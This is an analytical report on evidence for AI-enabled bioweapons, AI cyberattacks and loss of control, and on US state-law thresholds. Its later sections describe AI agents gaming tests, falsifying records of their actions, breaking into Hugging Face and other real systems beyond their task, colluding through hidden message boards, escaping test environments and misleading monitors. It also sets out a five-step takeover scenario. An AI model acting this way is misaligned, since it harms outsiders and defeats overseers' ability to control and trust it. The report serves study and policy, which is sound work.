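Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with access to several AI models from 2025 answered about 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for people who had only the internet, so their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

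The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. On the virology test, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, so their scores may understate what they can do at work. On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used models, which suggests that many novices used the models badly.

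AI helped on every set of tasks except one, in which everyone received the key scientific paper. On that set, the group without AI scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the hardest part of the task, which was finding the right source. If so, some of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding and digesting public information. The study also had weaknesses. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with AI and without it, and some of them found test questions posted online.

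### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on AI assistance with hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

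The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many completed all three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work:

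| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells alive, participants who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

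The low success rate limits what the trial can show. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three, and a tripling about one time in four. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

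The result surprised experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), 77 forecasters and specialists predicted the outcome before learning it. Their median forecast was 27% of the AI group finishing. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%, while forecasters with strong records on other questions predicted 16%.

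### From written answers to the bench

A common explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The participants' accounts fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that a written answer only describes.

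In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, argue that people overstate this barrier. They distinguish routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills, of the kind that thousands of secondary-school and university students learn every year. Most of those students have teachers, though. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive without any teaching, but hardly anyone in either group managed the whole sequence.

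Bad advice was another obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the AI group's notebooks and chat records. The original study recorded that 56 people requested the right materials for the DNA task and 12 of them completed it, a success rate of 21%. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people began the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, so the success rate in the lab could have been as high as 41%. Poor laboratory skill may therefore explain fewer of the failures than the original figures suggested.

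The higher figure may be too optimistic, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, it suggests that manual skill was not the main barrier, so better advice from newer models could help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with poorly worded questions.

Written tests may also leave out the messier parts of laboratory work, such as interpreting failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI makes this point in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced 100 tasks based on routine experimental data in November 2026. Many earlier tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. A novice may also not notice that an answer is wrong, or know what to ask next. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a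 picture of their work for a model to examine.

What people can do also depends on their materials and time. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and supplies, and the participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and supplies and carry out the whole project in secret. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, a stronger motive or skilled accomplices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

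### Old models and rare attackers

The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. Developers had released stronger models by then, and have released several more since. GovAI recommends running a new trial every six months, because a careful trial takes too long to run between a model's completion and its release. It also advises developers to prepare protections before a trial shows that they are urgent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This suggests that the errors models made in 2025 are not a reliable indication of what models do now, although a novice might still be unable to follow accurate guidance.

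An average can also hide AI's effect on the few people who matter most. Suppose that one novice in a thousand has the talent and persistence to succeed with AI but would fail without it. A group of 77 people would have a 7% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance. The trial's results are therefore consistent with such people existing or not existing. Larger trials could narrow the range of plausible rates, and studies that deliberately recruit the most capable people would do so with fewer participants.

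Parry and colleagues asked their respondents how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. A quarter of the first answers were 0.005% or lower, and another quarter were 1% or higher. The respondents said they would roughly double their estimate if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

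These forecasts can be compared with the break-even probability for the hypothetical $10 million precaution, which is 0.0033% a year for a $1 trillion loss. Even a probability of 0.005% would justify the precaution. But this comparison could greatly overstate the case for it, because the forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks in which AI plays no part. If AI were responsible for a tenth of the risk and the precaution removed 30% of that tenth, the break-even probability would be 0.033%. The median forecast would still justify the precaution, but the lowest quarter of forecasts would not.

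### Novices and trained people

There is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer biology questions better, and moderate evidence that it speeds up some of their laboratory work. The evidence does not show that AI has enabled novices to produce a biological weapon. The best laboratory evidence concerns models that are now more than a year old. The reanalysis and the improvement in models are both reasons to expect a larger effect today, but no published trial has measured the current effect.

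Trained people start much closer to success, so a smaller benefit from AI could matter more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI can help scientists from neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-related planning task with the model as without it. In a later trial of 33 such biologists, those with Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on a plan for a catastrophic biological attack, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

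These were written exercises run by the company that makes the models, and no published trial has tested trained people in a laboratory. The evidence on trained people is therefore more limited, although they are probably the more dangerous group.

Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It said it held this judgement with some uncertainty. It reached the same conclusion about a later model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Because a developer has a commercial reason to play down such dangers, the admission about known weapons is more credible, but the reassurance about new weapons needs outside checking.

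Some evidence also comes from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biology research. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked the conversations although no law required it to. Such cases show that trained people use these models for sensitive work, but don't by themselves establish that anyone intended to build a weapon or how far the model's answers would have advanced the work.

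There is much less evidence on chemical weapons for both groups. The Tokyo attack shows that the harm can happen, but it came decades before these models. The 2022 demonstration did not test whether AI helps anyone make or release a chemical.

### Where a rule could act

Developers can intervene in the early stages of an attack by making their models refuse dangerous requests or by filtering the answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This shows that the safeguards of 2025 let novices get a lot of help with sensitive biology. It does not mean that nine in ten attackers would succeed, because the figure measures an absence of complaints and many of the questions came from ordinary biology tests.

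Stricter filters hinder legitimate research. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the model's filter to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it was stopping too many harmless ones. The model continued to block sensitive work in virology and toxicology. Soice and colleagues proposed removing the most dangerous publications from training data instead, and estimated that this would affect less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. Unlike a filter on a company's servers, this would also limit what open-weight models know at release, although users could later add the missing material.

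Another option is to restrict access to dangerous materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a frontier model, an open-weight model or a textbook. The case for it therefore does not depend on how much AI adds to the risk, where the evidence is weakest. Screening also applies to trained people, whom a model's refusal may only slow down.

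Soice and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many DNA suppliers did not screen orders and that manufacturers had not built screening into desktop machines that make DNA. They recommended checking every order, including samples that customers send to contract laboratories, against an up-to-date list of hazards. Gounder was still describing gaps in DNA screening in September 2026. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not address these gaps, because they place duties on model developers and not on DNA suppliers.

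DNA screening does not protect against chemical weapons, or against someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory or collects it from nature. AI may also make screening less effective. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents did better than the median expert on a test of evading DNA screening. A screening rule would therefore need to require regular tests against current models, much like the tests that a model's own safeguards need.

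According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), restricting information and materials may stop an individual but will mostly fail against a state with its own scientists and laboratories. States have to be deterred by other means. The case for safeguards on AI models or DNA orders is therefore strongest where the threat comes from individuals and small groups, especially those who already have some training.

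## Evidence on AI cyberattacks and loss of control

Evidence on AI cyberattacks is more direct than evidence on weapons, because researchers can give a model a network of computers and tell it to break in. Evidence on loss of control used to come mostly from invented scenarios. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The agents broke into another company's systems although nobody had told them to, which provided evidence for both threats.

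### Measured ability

Breaking into a computer usually takes a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) and an exploit (working code that takes advantage of the flaw). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was far better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it found unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

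The bigger change was in exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Other developers may therefore reach it without aiming for it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that OpenAI later paused work on its Astra model after the model passed a "critical threshold" in cyber capability.

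Anthropic was describing its own product, and it could publish few details for others to check because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed. Outside contractors did review 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed to capture a second network, built to resemble industrial control systems. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly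 in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version captured the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

The simulated networks were easier targets than those of most large companies. Nobody was defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests have also become too easy to rank the best models, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, so they provide little evidence of how much further models' ability to attack networks has grown.

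### From a flaw to a billion dollars

A vulnerability causes no harm by itself. To cause a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, an attacker needs an exploit that works on real machines and a way to reach either many of them or a few critical ones. The damage also has to spread faster than defenders can contain it. If each affected organisation lost $1 million, the attack would have to hit a thousand organisations.

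Many flaws do not get past the first of these steps. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that nearly every large video service uses, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' data apart, but could not produce a working exploit.

Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage before current AI models existed, so it is well established that cyberattacks can do serious harm. The documented attacks with AI are much smaller. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude did most of the work, and people made the main decisions. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state, but this attribution rests largely on the company's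 own account. mbgsec (2025), a security blog, objected that Anthropic had released no technical data that would let others investigate, and asked why Chinese attackers would choose an American model when they had plenty of Chinese ones.

Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, the campaign may fall outside the state laws' definition because people supervised the model. Espionage also differs from destruction, although an intruder who can copy files can often delete them. There is less public evidence about ordinary criminals. ITPro reports that they sell discounted access to AI models on underground forums. This shows demand for the models, but not how buyers use them.

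Defenders can use the same ability. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of making software safer. The researchers expect language models to favour defenders in the end, though they may favour attackers in the short term. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer leaves the attacker to write the exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack.

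Anthropic first gave the model to a group of companies that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before others found them. It has since opened the programme to other security teams, with three levels of access, according to Anthropic (2026). The benefit depends on how many flaws are fixed, and at the time of the announcement software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. A rule that kept such models off the market would also keep them from defenders, and would not stop attackers who had a comparable model from elsewhere.

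### Staged experiments and their critics

Much of the evidence on loss of control comes from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, Claude Fable 5 had to run a business and took part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

In another test, which Anthropic built in 2026, models had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated internet, but could do so only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.

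In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, read human traits into the animals' behaviour and had no strong theory to test.

Anthropic's hacking exercise gives the comparison some support. The scenario was contrived, since an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour and the task had no honest solution. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. In every run where the model took a severely harmful action, its written reasoning correctly described some part of the situation as fake. Other models may recognise a test even when their written reasoning does not mention it.

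Critics also object that many staged experiments have no control condition. An 82% rate of harmful actions would be easier to interpret if the same model had also been tested on a similar task that had a permitted solution. Comparing models helps a little. The same scenario produced harmful actions in 12% of one model's runs and 82% of another's, so the scenario alone does not explain the harmful actions.

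The objection about human motives is harder to answer. When a model writes that it wants something, the sentence may reflect the process that drives its actions, or it may only repeat a phrase from the human writing it learned from. Researchers who quote the sentence as evidence of a motive assume the first explanation. To support it, they would need to show that changing the supposed motive changes what the model does.

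### Ordinary use

Evidence from everyday work avoids some of these problems, but most of it concerns minor misbehaviour. About 25 of the 44 cases of misaligned behaviour that METR analysed for its report on early 2026 involved deception, according to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. In five cases, the deception could have fooled a user who looked closely. METR also found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tests that would take a person eight hours or more.

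Similar behaviour occurs in training. Anthropic flagged between about 2% and 4% of its recent models' training episodes because the model had recognised a rule, justified breaking it and then broken it. The most common justification, in 42% of the flagged episodes for Mythos 5, was that the tests would not check whether the rule was followed. Researchers call cheating on tests in this way reward hacking. Training can strengthen the habit because developers often reward a model automatically for passing a test, so a model that cheats without being caught gets the same reward as one that does the work.

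Serious harm to outsiders seems to be much rarer. Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts, many from training and testing, and found only four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, all in hacking tests. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. These are the companies' own findings, and both companies searched after they had learned what to look for.

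### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking requests in its public products, as is usual in such tests.

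Many of the 898 tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on tasks like these looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some agents assigned work to others, who took it on. The great majority of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

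The agents seemed to be trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 wrote about getting information on the scorer or access to it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

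The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records of their own actions, mostly as small experiments intended to deceive the scoring program. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to hide from people.

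Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of the problem. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how important this was. OpenAI says its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, staff discovered what had happened.

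Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of it. They warn that these copies made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

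### Other incidents in 2026

The news led Anthropic to disclose four incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a September follow-up. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. AISI had a similar incident in July, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access.

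| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database | A simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | A real company that it assumed was part of the exercise |
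| Internal Anthropic research model | Broke into outside systems, then stopped | A copy of the internet, until it recognised that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task | Machines set up for the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5, in AISI's test | Tried to get malicious code into a public project, using invented identities | Unclear |

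In July, Anthropic treated its first three cases as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had instead concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

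The new conclusion is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 go ahead much less often. Mythos 5 carried on even when the edited evidence pointed more clearly to a real target, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns from the point where it had originally stopped, so its original decision was partly luck.

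According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a volunteer who maintained a public project refused the malicious code.

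### What unplanned incidents add

Some objections to staged experiments do not apply to these events. Nobody wrote a scenario to see whether agents would attack Hugging Face, and the victims were real. But the conditions were unusual. The models had instructions to hack something, their normal safeguards were off, and several had tasks they could not complete honestly. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports the objection that neither company's incidents would have happened without prompting. This is true, although the models' instructions did not include attacking these victims.

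Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos described the Hugging Face break-in as more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* said the same of Anthropic's first three cases. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. But faulty isolation explains only how the agents got access. Most models in AISI's test had open internet access and did not misuse it, so a full explanation also has to include differences between the models.

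Anthropic's reruns and AISI's comparison of seven models supply some of the missing control conditions, but the agents' motives remain unclear. Anthropic writes that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the messages in the Hugging Face attack about sacrifice and helping "peers". A simpler explanation is that communication and mutual help were useful for passing the test, and that training had made the agents extremely persistent. But a drive to pass their own tests does not explain why some agents gave up their chance of passing to get information for others. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

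The motive makes little difference to the victims. The incidents show that a model can attack outsiders over many hours without a human directing it to, and that a developer can fail to notice. They also show why the two threats are hard to separate. An agent needs hacking skill to get past technical controls, so every improvement in that skill also increases what an agent could do against its developer's wishes.

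### Temporary and lasting loss of control

OpenAI's agents were in one respect easy to stop, but they were much harder to correct. Most of the activity ended when a large number of runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later. OpenAI had rebuilt the affected system in early July, which erased earlier agents' messages, but new agents had set up another message board by 8 July. The behaviour came back because copies of the same model found similar solutions to similar tasks, not because any single group of agents had survived the rebuild.

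Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, makes the case for a larger danger in Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months earlier, the typical documented case was a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and some passed their work to successors. Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and sets out how the rest might happen:

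1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which Cotra thinks they will probably be capable of within six months.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. They draw newer, more capable models into the operation.
4. The company hands over so much work that the agents control its future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, and the agents can seize power.

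The events of July are evidence for the first step, because agents operated inside OpenAI without permission and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. But their aim was a test score, and they did not try to keep a hidden operation going for its own sake. Cotra responds that they could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to deceive people rather than a scoring program, and that the next warning may be harder to see.

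Evidence on the second step is mixed. OpenAI's monitors worked well in a test on the July transcripts, but the company already knew what they should find. At Anthropic, one monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The later steps are extrapolation, and small differences in judgement about them greatly change the conclusion. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance of happening. At 90% each, the chance would be 59%. The incidents of 2026 do not show which figure is more accurate. METR, Cotra's employer, judged in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low that July, mainly because the models' capabilities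 were limited.

Cotra's argument also assumes that misbehaviour will keep growing. Two data points six months apart are a weak basis for a trend, and newer models have not always behaved worse. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 never tried. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, and now considers this a mistake.

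The rates in these simulations vary widely, even though all the models come from one company. Anthropic gave eight of the models programming and data tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of the test environment, and counted how often they tried to cross it.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to get out |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% |
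| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

These are staged tests, so they do not measure the chance of an attack on outsiders. But Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the eight, which suggests that greater capability need not lead to frequent attempts, and that developers can do a good deal to reduce them. A result of 0% in a limited number of runs does not rule out a low rate, which may still be too high for a company that runs a very large number of agents. At a rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 runs would include about ten attempts.

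### Observed and extrapolated threats

For each kind of conduct that the state laws name, the evidence now consists of some observed events and an extrapolation from them.

| Conduct in the state laws | What people have observed | What remains extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a weapon | Better answers and plans, and some help in the laboratory | That someone completes and uses a weapon because of AI |
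| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Agents breaking into real organisations | Damage of $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | Taking private data and login details | Violence or extortion by a model acting alone |
| Evading the control of a developer or user | Agents getting around OpenAI's controls for weeks | An escape that people cannot reverse, or one that causes mass harm |

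None of the incidents of 2026 came close to the scale of harm set out in the laws. Worms have caused billions of dollars of damage and, separately, AI agents have attacked real companies unsupervised. An AI cyberattack on the scale in the laws would have to combine the two. A lasting loss of control has no precedent at any scale, so the argument that it could happen depends on the steps Cotra describes and on how quickly models improve.

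## Numerical thresholds for covered models and catastrophic harm

The state laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, require safety plans only from developers with revenue above a certain amount, and cover only harms above a certain size. Legislators picked round numbers for all three thresholds, and none of the laws cites a study showing that danger begins at any of them.

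| Threshold | Where it came from | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 | Which models the state laws cover |
| 10²⁵ operations | Negotiations on the EU's AI Act at about the same time | Which models the EU presumes to pose systemic risk |
| $500 million in yearly revenue | SB 53, in place of the training-cost tests in earlier bills | Which developers must have a safety plan |
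| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | SB 53, whose earlier drafts said 100 | Which harms count as catastrophic |
| More than $1 billion in damage | Bills after SB 1047, which said $500 million | Which harms count as catastrophic |

### Compute and revenue

CSIS traces the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the federal government on models above it. President Trump later revoked the order, but state legislators kept the number. No model was known to have reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so the threshold separated existing models from the next generation rather than safe models from dangerous ones. EU negotiators used the order as a benchmark but set their threshold at a tenth of that figure.

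Other authors have chosen very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give figures. Those four would prohibit training above compute thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Some of this variation reflects different aims, but a thousandfold range also suggests that there is no shared evidence for setting a number.

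The revenue threshold replaced a threshold based on training cost. SB 1047 and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act both covered only models trained with at least $100 million of compute. Both tests exempt small companies, but training cost describes the model, while revenue mainly indicates whether the developer can afford to comply. In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues considered generic thresholds based on the developer undesirable. Under the revenue threshold, a start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no product could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without having to write a safety plan.

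### Estimating training compute

A common formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute a model's main training run takes:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *N* counts only the active ones.

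Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one, so the model would fall under the EU's strictest duties but outside all three state laws. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens.

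The formula leaves out the compute used for post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant or agent. State laws count this compute too, so the estimate is a minimum.

### The argument for a compute threshold

The argument for using compute has three premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. More capable models are more dangerous.
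3. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before they finish training it.

If all three are true, a law can identify the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone has tested them. Bommasani and colleagues add that compute can be measured with fairly authoritative methods, and that the companies running the data centres may be able to verify it. The burden is also limited, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025).

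The link between compute and capability is strongest among models built in similar ways at about the same time, and it weakens as methods improve. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a summary of the company's technical report, the newer design used training compute 2.5 times as efficiently. If efficiency improved that much every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take 4 × 10²⁵ in the second and about 6 × 10²⁴ in the fourth, below even the EU threshold. One company's improvement does not establish a general rate, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

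Developers can also make a small model more capable through distillation, or training it on the outputs of a larger one. New York's legislators once planned to cover distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS attributes this to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model released in January 2025, and notes that a rule about distillation would not cover small models made powerful in other ways. The final law does not mention distillation.

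Extra computation when people use a model has a similar effect. A model can reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem, as when Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview a thousand times to look for flaws in OpenBSD. The model's training compute is the same whether someone runs it once or a thousand times. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing thresholds accounts for this computation. It also cites research on four ways to get frontier capabilities and stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation to run a model.

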